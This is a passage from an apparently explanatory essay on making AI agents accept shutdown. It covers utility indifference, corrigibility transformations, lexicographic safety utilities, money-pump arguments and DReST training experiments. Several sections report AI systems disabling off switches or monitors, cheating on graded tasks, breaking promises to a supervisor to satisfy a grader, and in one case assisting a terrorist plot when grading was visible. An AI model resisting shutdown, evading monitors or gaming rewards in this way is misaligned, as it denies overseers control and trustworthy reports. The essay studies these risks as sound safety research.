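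The system also has to calculate f from the same predictions it uses to choose its actions. If a separate program supplied f and set it more than 2.5 points too high, the system in the example would provoke the press. If f were more than 2.5 points too low, the system would hinder it.

### What the compensation ignores

With this correction, the expected utility of every first action equals E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]. The system therefore chooses its first action as if nobody would press the button, and it attaches no value to being ready for a press.

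Suppose the agent is writing software for the warehouse's forklifts, and including a function that stops them on command would lower its score for normal work by 0.01 points. After the shutdown button is pressed, U_S is 5 if the forklifts stop and −1,000 if they keep running.

| Forklift software | Utility if not pressed | f | Utility if pressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the stop function | 99.99 | 94.99 | 5 + 94.99 = 99.99 |
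| Without it | 100 | 1,100 | −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 |

The system leaves the function out because the correction term compensates it for the damage. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the saving or how great the harm. For the same reason, the system would use no resources to repair a broken button or check that a command had come from the operator. It would also sign a contract that earned it a penny if nobody pressed the button and lost it a million points if somebody did.

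Another fault is that the system can gain by having its button pressed after bad luck. Suppose the system will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] rises to 10 and the system builds the arm. A system that could not reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

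### Repairs to indifference

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem with luck. One way is to compensate the system only for what normal work would have yielded from its actual position. If the coin lands tails, normal work would yield nothing, so the system gets nothing whether or not somebody presses the button, and it gains nothing from the arm.

To solve the forklift problem as well, the system can choose its first action as if the chance of having to shut down were a fixed number p, whatever it does. If p is 10%, including the stop function scores 0.9 × 99.99 + 0.1 × 5, or about 90.5. Leaving it out scores 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the system includes it. Because p never changes, the system still gains nothing by encouraging or preventing a button press.

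The designer has to choose p and the scale of U_S, which together determine how much work the system will sacrifice to stay ready for shutdown. With these numbers, it would give up all 100 points. Soares and colleagues warn against giving readiness absolute priority, because the system might waste vast resources repeatedly checking that it can stop. They also point out that a safe shutdown is hard to define. A system halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping its machinery at once, but dismantling everything first might take days.

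Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, describes a safety layer that stops a utility maximiser from resisting authorised changes to its goals. Agents with this layer, unlike the original indifference agents, have an incentive to protect key parts of it. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes and illustrates it with a simulator. In a hostile universe, other forces may be strong enough to break it.

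*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a later version of Holtman's approach, which adds a balancing term to cancel the expected effect of a change of goal. Hudson objects that this version requires a model of the world that leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signal. This is a serious restriction for a capable system, which would probably know that its goals are stored in a computer that people can edit.

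### Acting as if it could refuse

Hudson's own method starts with almost any goal and constructs a version that accepts updates, including shutdown. The procedure has four steps:

1. Let the system refuse any update at no cost, so that each action has an "accept" version and a "refuse" version.
2. Score both versions by how well the action would serve the original goal if the system refused updates.
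3. Add a small bonus, δ, to the "accept" version.
4. Make the system care only about the score of its current action, with no weight on later scores.

If Q(s, a, refuse) is the predicted value, under the original goal, of taking action a in state s while refusing updates, the new reward for accepting is Q(s, a, refuse) + δ.

Suppose again that there is a 50% chance of a press, that shutdown is worth nothing under the original goal, and that disabling the switch costs 1 point and always works:

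| Action | Original goal | New goal, δ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work and refuse shutdown | 100 | 100 |
| Work and accept shutdown | 50 | 101 |
| Disable the switch and refuse | 99 | 99 |
| Disable the switch and accept | 99 | 100 |

Because the system can refuse shutdown without penalty, disabling the switch would be wasted effort. The bonus then makes accepting shutdown better than refusing it. The fourth step is essential because a system that added up these scores over many days would have an incentive to stay on and collect more of them.

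Hudson calls a goal corrigible if a guarantee that it would survive authorised updates never changes which actions are best. Hudson's main theorem assumes that the original goal does not value having a particular goal for its own sake, and that an action has the same effects whatever goal lies behind it. Under these assumptions, the new goal is corrigible, and the system serves the original goal as well as before until the first update request. Hudson also proves that the system will let people interrupt an action partway through.

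This method solves the coin problem. Pressing the button after tails gains nothing, because a system that refused shutdown would still have tails. But the system plans as if it will refuse every update, so it would still leave the stop function out of the forklift software. Hudson suggests that the original goal can deal with harm caused by shutdown. However, a system that assumes it will refuse shutdown never includes such harm in its predictions, so the goal would have to reward being ready for shutdown directly.

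Hudson adds a penalty for creating successor agents that lack the property. The penalty is larger than anything the system could gain, but it applies only to a known set of actions. Hudson suggests that, for now, this set might include training a neural network on a goal that is not corrigible, but does not give a general definition.

The system still maximises at every step, but it does not plan to maximise a total over its whole history. Planning of that kind gave the original system an incentive to stay on.

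### How well the transformation works

Hudson tested the method in a small simulated grid where an agent had to cross two tiles to reach its target. Each tile had a 90% chance of triggering shutdown, but only one was an authorised channel. The agent was supposed to disable the other tile and accept shutdown from the authorised one. With the transformation, agents accepted authorised shutdown in about 90% of the 64 training runs, which is about as often as the signal came. With every other method, they did so in fewer than 10%.

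One of the other methods gave agents 128 points for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the target. These agents always refused shutdown during initial training, and they rarely learned to accept it afterwards, even though accepting earned more points. The comparison therefore partly reflects what the agents managed to learn, as well as what their goals rewarded.

In another test, Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. When told to pass without getting caught, they disabled the monitor 73% of the time on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. But that prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the test mainly shows that they followed this instruction.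 Hudson expects training on the transformed goal to be more robust, but has not yet tested this on language models.

The margin for error may also be small. In the table, working and accepting scores only 1 point more than disabling and accepting, because disabling the switch loses 1 point. The bonus does not widen this gap, because both actions receive it. If the system overestimated the value of disabling by more than a point, it would disable the switch. Hudson acknowledges that the method does not discourage interference that loses no utility, and recommends making interference reduce utility at least slightly. A more capable system would probably find ways to interfere that lose less utility, so the margin could shrink as the system improved.

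### Ranked utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the system direct reasons to defer to people. It has five utilities, from most to least important:

1. Deference: 1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or shutting itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: 1 if all its messages are true, and −1 otherwise.
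4. Caution: a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. The task: ordinary usefulness, between −B and B.

The combination, which Nayebi calls lexicographic, is a single weighted sum, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the safety terms. If B is 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. Waiting for approval then scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if the system lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task. Acting without approval scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2.

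Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal system waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and minimises its impact before it pursues the task. The proof relies on a simple model in which a human's command to stop always takes effect if the system has waited. The system may also choose whichever true message best serves its task, so it could influence the human by selecting which truths to tell, unless the caution term prevents this. Nayebi also shows that corrigibility does not guarantee good results, using an example in which the human approves everything and a perfectly corrigible system does only harm.

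For many rounds, the theorem assumes that successors inherit the five utilities, and it requires the system to care very little about the future. Each safety margin must exceed a bound on what all later rounds could contribute. The margin for caution is at most α₄. The first three weights are all larger than α₄, so the bound is more than 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The margin can exceed the bound only if γ is below one ninth. If a round lasts a day, a reward tomorrow must then count for less than a ninth of the same reward today, and a warehouse system could hardly plan a month's stock. Nayebi gives a looser limit of up to one third, but derives it by raising one weight at a time. For systems that care more about the future, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards.

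Nayebi also argues that no single reward can satisfy all the conditions for corrigibility, which would support premise (3) if it were true in general. The argument assumes that the agent can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward. But the five utilities add up to a single reward, so a system that could rewire them would have the same incentive to do so. The five utilities avoid this problem only because no action in Nayebi's model can replace them.

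Nayebi proves that when the utilities are learned, the chance of a safety failure in one round is at most proportional to the errors in scoring and planning. With the weights above, if the system plans perfectly and scores every possible history within 0.01 points of the correct value, that chance is at most about 9%. The bound depends on the largest scoring error across all possible histories, and a maximiser tends to find large errors. Nayebi suggests ways to measure each utility in language models, but the main argument includes no test of the combined system.

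### Compared with agents that do not maximise

In Thornley's theft example, the neutral agent stole because it ignored how stealing affected its chance of being shut down. An agent with the original indifference correction would also steal, because it considers only the case where nobody presses the button, in which stealing earns $102 and working earns $101. Hudson's agent would make the same choice. Carelessness about provoking shutdown therefore isn't specific to agents with incomplete preferences. Nayebi's system would ask for approval first, giving a human the chance to refuse.

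The designs differ more when shutdown is likely. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of being shut down tonight and can earn either $1 today or $3 tomorrow. The original indifference agent and Hudson's agent both wait for the $3. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+, with weights that match these chances, takes the $1, because 0.99 × 1 is more than 0.01 × 3. A maximiser that assumes a fixed 99% chance of shutdown does the same if U_S also counts the money earned.

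Hudson criticises Thornley's proposal because it can reduce performance and because the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. The second criticism also applies to Hudson's own agent, which plans as if every refusal will succeed. Both designs also depend on the agent having to give something up to interfere. Nayebi's penalty for changing access to the switch applies even when the agent gives up nothing by interfering, but the system must then recognise every way people could lose access.

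If "the same behaviour" means only leaving the off switch alone and obeying it, the indifference function refutes premise (3) for an ideal agent. Building such an agent is harder, because developers would have to write the function into a system that explicitly maximises it, and they do not write a trained neural network's goals directly. Hudson's rewards and Thornley's training method are both meant for systems that learn. Hudson's method requires the system to predict what would happen if it refused updates, while POST requires developers only to measure how long each history lasts.

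## Whether such agents would turn into maximisers

Every design so far protects people only while the agent keeps the rule or preferences that make it safe. An old argument in AI safety implies that an agent won't keep them for long if it does not maximise expected utility. On this argument, such an agent will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return, so its developers will correct the fault, a better system will replace it, or it will rewrite itself.

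### The argument from exploitation

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro put this argument forward in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, later developed it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes someone whose preferences between cities go round in a circle, and who therefore wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. The general argument runs as follows:

1. If an agent's preferences violate any of the four axioms behind expected utility, some series of choices will leave it worse off for certain, by its own standards.
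2. Highly capable agents will not be open to such losses.
3. Highly capable agents therefore satisfy the axioms, and choose as expected-utility maximisers would.

Philosophers call such a series of choices a money pump. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales reconstructs the argument in much this form and rejects both premises. Bales also doubts that we would learn much from the conclusion, since any behaviour maximises some utility function, as in Shah's example of the twitching robot.

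### A money pump for preferential gaps

Let A be the teaching job from the first section, A+ the same job with £100 more a year, and B the research job abroad. The person prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. Suppose they hold A+ and someone offers them B. They have no preference, so they may accept. The school then offers them A, and again they may accept. If they accept both offers, they end up with the job they started with, at £100 a year less.

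The person may accept either offer, but their preferences don't require them to, as Thornley (2023), writing as EJT, points out in *There are no coherence theorems*. They can avoid the loss by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Once they have given up A+, this rule lets them keep B but not take A.

This policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, provided that the agent's preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices. Suppose the agent gives up X and moves on to a second choice. It would do so only if the second choice included some option C that is no worse than X, and the policy allows C. A conflict could arise only if the policy ruled out another option D that the agent prefers to C. But the policy rules out D only if D is worse than X. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than X, which contradicts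 the assumption that C is no worse than X.

A simpler policy is to accept a trade only for something strictly better. That also stops this pump, but an agent that holds A and can get A+ only by taking B first would refuse B and miss the improvement.

An agent can also choose a whole plan at the start and carry it out, even if it later prefers something else. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. It stops every money pump the agent can foresee, because the agent never starts a plan it considers worse than another. The person with the job offers needs less willpower than a resolute chooser, since keeping B never goes against what they want at the time.

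The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has constructed a money pump intended to be unavoidable for an agent with gaps. It assumes that what an agent should choose now does not depend on the options it has already passed up. Thornley replies that this assumption may or may not be true of rational people, but that as a prediction about AI it is false of any agent that follows the policy above.

Thornley also checked the theorems that people cite for the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and similar later theorems, derive expected utility from axioms and do not involve losses. "Dutch book" arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns policies that no other policy beats, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they do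 not apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

A commenter objected that these are obviously theorems about coherence, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. The objection is mostly about terminology. The request for an example is fair, and Thornley tries to describe such a system in his later work on POST.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we ask only whether we can model an AI system as a maximiser. On this view, the first premise instead fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a disaster, however small its probability. That may be unwise, but the agent gets some safety for its penny rather than losing it for nothing.

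### How strong the pressure is

Bales thinks the second premise is false too. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose that on a three-person board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards survive, presumably because hardly anyone can exploit these circular preferences.

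Someone who wants to exploit an AI system also has easier methods, such as lying to it, and these work on maximisers as well. Making a system consistent takes computing power and effort that developers could instead use to make it better informed. An AI system with circular preferences might also prefer not to have a consistent successor. If it prefers C to A, and its successor has to prefer A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A. By the original system's preferences, the successor will then have lost money and ended up with a worse outcome.

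Bales concludes that exploitation will push AI systems towards behaving like maximisers, mainly in situations they meet often and where a loss is likely. Grace (2021) makes a similar claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. This weaker claim seems right to me. It leaves room for agents that accept shutdown, because developers would want to keep the gaps in their agents' preferences and could train the agents to avoid particular losses in other ways.

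### A contract that completes preferences

A harder argument to answer is that agents with gaps would choose to close them. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, treat such an agent as a committee of "subagents", each with its own utility function and a veto. The committee prefers one thing to another only if every member does. Their example has two members, John and David, who must share a pizza:

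| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But David likes anchovy more than either and John likes it less than either, so the pair has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

Suppose John and David face one of two equally likely situations. In one, they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and John vetoes the swap. In the other, they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni, and David vetoes the swap. They therefore eat mushroom or anchovy, each half the time, which gives David an average of 2 and John 1.5. If they agree in advance to give up both vetoes, they eat anchovy or pepperoni, each half the time, and their averages rise to 2.5 and 2. The pair now ranks pepperoni above anchovy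 and anchovy above mushroom, so its preferences no longer have gaps.

The contract needs adjusting if the situations are not equally likely. If they start with anchovy three times in four, giving up both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up the veto with probability one third, they eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom the rest of the time. David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

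Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and some third option. Preferences without such a trio fit a utility function, so a maximiser's preferences are the only ones that an agent has no reason to change. POST agents have many of these trios, such as a long history with 3 paperclips, a long one with 2 and a short one with 1.

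They mention some weaknesses. Their subagents plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This is odd, although it makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences in advance. Subagents that expect different offers may also find no contract that suits both.

Most agents are not committees, but this is a less serious weakness. A single agent that satisfies the independence axiom and prefers pepperoni to mushroom will also prefer a 25% chance of pepperoni to a 25% chance of mushroom when the other 75% is anchovy in both cases. It therefore has the same reason to adopt the plan.

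### Petersen's rule and the reply to it

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) shows that an agent can avoid these losses and keep the gaps in its preferences. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent may pick any plan it now finds acceptable, unless that plan was worse at an earlier point than another plan it now finds acceptable. In the job example, the agent can end with A+ or B but never with A. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never ends up with a plan when it could have had one it prefers, and extends the result to many cases with uncertainty.

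The remaining worry is that the agent may still act as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. The pizza example shows why this is a serious concern. With equally likely situations, the pair has four plans:

| Swaps accepted | David's average | John's average | Ranking that would produce the plan, best first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 2 | 1.5 | None that puts pepperoni above mushroom |
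| Mushroom for anchovy | 3 | 1 | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |
| Anchovy for pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |
| Both | 2.5 | 2 | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |

Petersen's rule excludes accepting neither swap, because that is worse for both members than accepting both. Each of the other three plans is one that a maximiser with some ranking would choose.

Wentworth objected in a comment under Petersen's post that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. That could mean making sure that somebody presses the shutdown button, or that nobody does. It doesn't help the operator that the agent might have picked a different plan.

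Petersen replies that picking something does not amount to preferring it. Once a mule that cannot compare hay with water starts walking to the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but next time it may walk to the water. Petersen agrees that this freedom to pick either option is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown. Thornley's proposal relies on other conditions for that, and uses gaps in the agent's preferences to remove any reason to make one length of history more likely than another.

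Gaps can partly close when options the agent did not foresee appear. Under an extended version of the rule, an agent that gave up A+ for B, and only later learns that A is available, must refuse A. Petersen proves a limit on this for cases without chance events. If the options fall into groups, and the agent has preferences only within each group, it can still choose any group's best option. For a POST agent, each group would contain the histories of one length.

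Petersen left it to later work to apply the rule to Thornley's proposal, and the two may not fit together easily. Take a neutral agent, which in Thornley's sense never accepts a worse result at each length merely to change the odds of shutdown. It is waiting for a coin toss, and there is a 50% chance of early shutdown whichever way the coin lands:

| | Earnings if shut down early | Earnings if it runs on |
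| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | $6 | $6 |
| Tails | $2 | $10 |
| Average | $4 | $8 |

Suppose that for $1 the agent can raise the chance of early shutdown to 99% after heads and lower it to 1% after tails. Early shutdown would nearly always follow heads, and continued running would nearly always follow tails. After paying the dollar, the agent would average $4.96 if it is shut down early and $8.96 if it keeps running. Both averages are higher than without the payment, so a neutral agent prefers this plan before the toss. The plan is in effect a contract between a subagent that cares about short histories and one that cares about long ones. But as in the earlier coin-toss example, the agent would refuse to pay once the coin had landed.

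What it does therefore depends on how it plans:

- A resolute agent adopts the plan and carries it out, so it works to prevent shutdown after tails.
- An agent that predicts its own later choices sees that it would not pay, and leaves shutdown alone unless it can set up something in advance that it cannot undo.
- An agent that does neither might pay a cent for a device that will carry out the plan, and then, after the toss, pay another cent to remove the device before it spends the dollar. It loses two cents for certain.

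Resolute choice protects this agent from the money pump but also leads it to interfere with shutdown. Wentworth's worry is therefore justified for some neutral agents, and developers would need to know how an agent plans as well as what it prefers.

### Satisficers that build maximisers

A satisficer has no reason either to become a maximiser or to avoid creating one. Suppose the warehouse system accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance of full shelves. It could do the ordering itself, or it could start a second program with the single instruction to make full shelves as likely as possible. The second program would disable the off switch and reach 95%, so this plan is acceptable too. If the system takes the first acceptable plan it finds, it might easily take this one, because giving a single instruction is simpler than placing a month of orders.

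An exact target, like that of the apple-buying robot, rules out a helper that overshoots, but not one told to hit the target by any means. A quantiliser is better protected. If its baseline would start such a helper once in a million times and q is 10%, the quantiliser does so at most once in 100,000 times. However, people write optimising software all the time, so a baseline copied from human behaviour might start such helpers much more often.

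### What training seems to produce

The available evidence tests the argument only indirectly. A direct test would be to train gaps into a capable model, train it further for performance alone, and see whether the gaps survived.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models which of two hypothetical outcomes they preferred, and tested how well a utility function fitted the answers. The fit was better for larger models, whose preferences were also more often transitive. This is some evidence that models become more coherent as they become more capable. But the models had to pick one outcome each time, so they could not report a gap in their preferences. To tell a gap from indifference, an experimenter would have to improve one outcome slightly and see whether the model then reliably chose it. A model's answers about hypothetical outcomes may also be a poor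 guide to how it acts.

Other researchers have asked whether reinforcement learning produces models that aim at reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task.

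Both copies then faced tasks in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

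The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

One theoretical argument is that varied training favours reward-seeking, because a habit that helps with only one kind of task gets reinforced only on that kind, whereas working out what the grader wants can get reinforced on all of them. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test arguments like the one about varied training, most of which have so far been qualitative.

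A reward-seeking model need not be a maximiser with one fixed goal. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated often on graded tasks, but it refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to help by telling it it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. This looks more like a habit triggered by grading than a goal the model pursues everywhere.

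Training could also favour goals close to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a model's goal might be to have each of its actions reinforced, or to be deployed regardless of the reward it gets. A model with the second goal would have an obvious reason to care about shutdown.

Developers can apparently train much of the cheating away. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several other companies' models cheated more than 10% of the time. But a low rate does not show that a model has stopped seeking reward, because a reward-seeker that recognised the test would also behave well. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between user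 and grader as a test and sided with the user.

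## Maximisers that forget or must pay for information

Training may push other kinds of agent towards maximising, but an ordinary maximiser can also come to behave like one of them. If it forgets what it has done, it may do best by choosing at random. If it must pay to learn what its options are worth, it may do best by taking the first one that is good enough. Both effects count against premise (4), that limiting a maximiser's information does not produce the behaviour that the more general rules allow.

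### The absent-minded driver

In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein imagined someone driving home on a road with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. The second leads home and is worth 4. Driving past both exits leads to a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look identical, and the driver knows before setting out that at an exit they won't remember whether they have already passed one.

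A driver with a normal memory would pass the first exit, take the second and get a payoff of 4. The absent-minded driver cannot follow that plan, because any fixed rule treats both exits alike. Always exiting gives 0 and never exiting gives 1.

Suppose instead that the driver continues with probability p at each exit. The chance of getting home is then p(1 − p), and the chance of ending up at the motel is p². The expected payoff is

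4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so the payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A driver who maximises expected payoff therefore chooses at random, and does better than with any fixed choice.

Randomising never raises an ordinary maximiser's expected payoff above that of its best single option, because the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities. The absent-minded driver can gain from randomising because the same decision applies at both exits, which makes the expected payoff nonlinear in the probability of exiting.

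Piccione and Rubinstein also noticed that the best plan seems to change once the driver reaches an exit. A driver who continues two times in three reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so any exit they reach has a 3/5 chance of being the first. If the driver works out a new plan from that 3/5 chance, the best probability of continuing seems to be 1/3. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the driver controls only the present choice and should take their behaviour at the other exit as given. Continuing is then worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, and exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. On their account, randomising is strictly better as a plan, and the driver has no reason to depart from it at an exit because both choices are worth the same.

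An observer could easily mistake this driver for an agent with a preferential gap. By Thornley's behavioural definition, the driver in the original case has no preference between exiting and continuing, because the driver chooses at random. If the motel improves from 1 to 1.5, the best probability of continuing rises to 0.8, so the driver still chooses at random. If the motel improves to 2, the driver always continues.

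### When every good policy is random

Reinforcement learning has a general version of this contrast. In a fully observed Markov decision process, the agent can always see its current state, which includes everything that affects what happens next. Thornley points out that such a task always has an optimal policy that never randomises. In each state some action has the highest value, and mixing it with other actions cannot raise the average.

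This guarantee fails when the agent cannot see the whole state. In 1994 Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan gave an example that we can adapt to a delivery robot. Each day the robot goes to one of two loading docks. It earns a point if it switches docks from the day before and loses a point if it doesn't, but it can neither see nor remember which dock it used last. The robot loses a point every day after the first if it always goes to the same dock, but breaks even on average if it chooses by tossing a coin.

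A robot that could remember its own moves would alternate and earn a point every day, even if it could not tell the docks apart by looking. So the robot needs the coin because it forgets. The philosopher Thomas Icard also argues in *Why Be Random?* (2021) that random choice can be rational for agents with limited memories.

### Paying to look

Suppose the warehouse system needs a supplier. The value of each quote is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each quote costs 0.02 to obtain. The system can stop at any time and take the best quote so far.

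Let z be the value of that quote. The next one beats it with probability 1 − z, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − z)/2. The expected gain from one more quote is therefore (1 − z)²/2. The system should keep looking while this is more than 0.02 and stop when it is less. The two are equal when

(1 − z)²/2 = 0.02,

which gives z = 0.8. A maximiser therefore accepts the first quote worth at least 0.8. It needs five quotes on average, which cost 0.1 in total, and the quote it accepts is worth 0.9 on average, so it ends up with 0.8.

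In any one search this looks just like satisficing. But a satisficer has a fixed standard, whereas the maximiser calculates its standard from the cost of looking and the range of quotes:

| Cost of a quote | Lowest quote it accepts | Average number of quotes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 |

If quotes ranged from 0 to 2 and still cost 0.02 each, the standard would rise to about 1.72. (The divergence penalties used on language models work in a similar way if we read them as a price on the information an agent uses to depart from its baseline.)

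The effort of searching makes a system milder only about options it has not found yet. If the warehouse system has already found that disabling its off switch would help, it needs no further search and will disable the switch. Like a satisficer, it might also stop at a harmful plan if that was the first one to meet its standard.

### Training agents to choose at random

Forgetting is useful in the proposal for agents with no preference between histories of different lengths. The usual way of rewarding such an agent in training would teach it to pick whichever length brought the most reward. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

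The agent goes through the same small task many times in a row. In each run it can collect coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. In run number i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long run. The other factor shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

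In a series of two runs, with two possible lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects all it can gets 1 from the first run. From the second it gets 0.9^0.5, or about 0.949, if that run has the same length as the first, and 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.054, if it has the other length. An agent that remembered its first choice would choose the other length the second time, for a total of about 2.054.

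But the agent cannot remember, and the second run looks exactly like the first. If it chooses the long run with probability p, the two lengths differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and its expected total is about 1.949 + 0.211p(1 − p). This total is highest, at about 2.001, when p = 1/2, compared with 1.949 for always choosing the same length. As with the driver, the agent does best by randomising because the same decision applies on both occasions.

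Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that, for any series of more than one run, the best policy under this reward collects everything available at each length and chooses between the lengths with equal probability. The claim about equal probabilities fails for some long series. In their main experiment, λ was 0.9 and each series had 64 runs. With two lengths, an agent that always collected all it could would earn about 66.9 by choosing evenly, but about 67.6 by choosing one length 70% of the time. With the same λ but only 32 runs, choosing evenly earns more than a 70:30 split. Late in a long series, the reward for a length that the agent has seldom chosen is several times the usual amount, and an uneven policy benefits from this. The error matters little to the proposal, which needs the choice to be random but not perfectly even.

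The resulting agent maximises expected reward with a limited memory, which supports the critics. But its choices between histories have gaps, so no utility function over histories represents them, which supports the other side. Thornley and colleagues describe one small maze in which agents reliably chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose at random between the better long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. In another maze, agents chose at random between that short run and the long run with the coin worth 1. Improving the long run therefore did not produce a preference for it over the short run. However, the researchers trained a separate agent for each maze, so no single agent showed the whole pattern.

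### Experiments in small mazes

In their main experiment, Thornley and colleagues used a grid with three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed a button. The agent could see its own position and which coins and buttons remained, but nothing about earlier runs. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins, for 131,072 runs each.

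They measured the agent's "usefulness", the share of the available coins it collects given the length it has chosen, and its "neutrality", the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

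A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time. The agents trained with the ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button and went for the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, then collected the coin worth 3 if they had pressed it and the coin worth 2 if they had not. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the other agents, because each run trained them on both coins and lengths.

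In realistic tasks nobody will know m exactly, so Thornley and colleagues ran a test without dividing by it. One length offered a coin worth 1, and the other offered a coin worth anywhere from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. At 0.5, an agent still chooses its less frequent length about 11% of the time.

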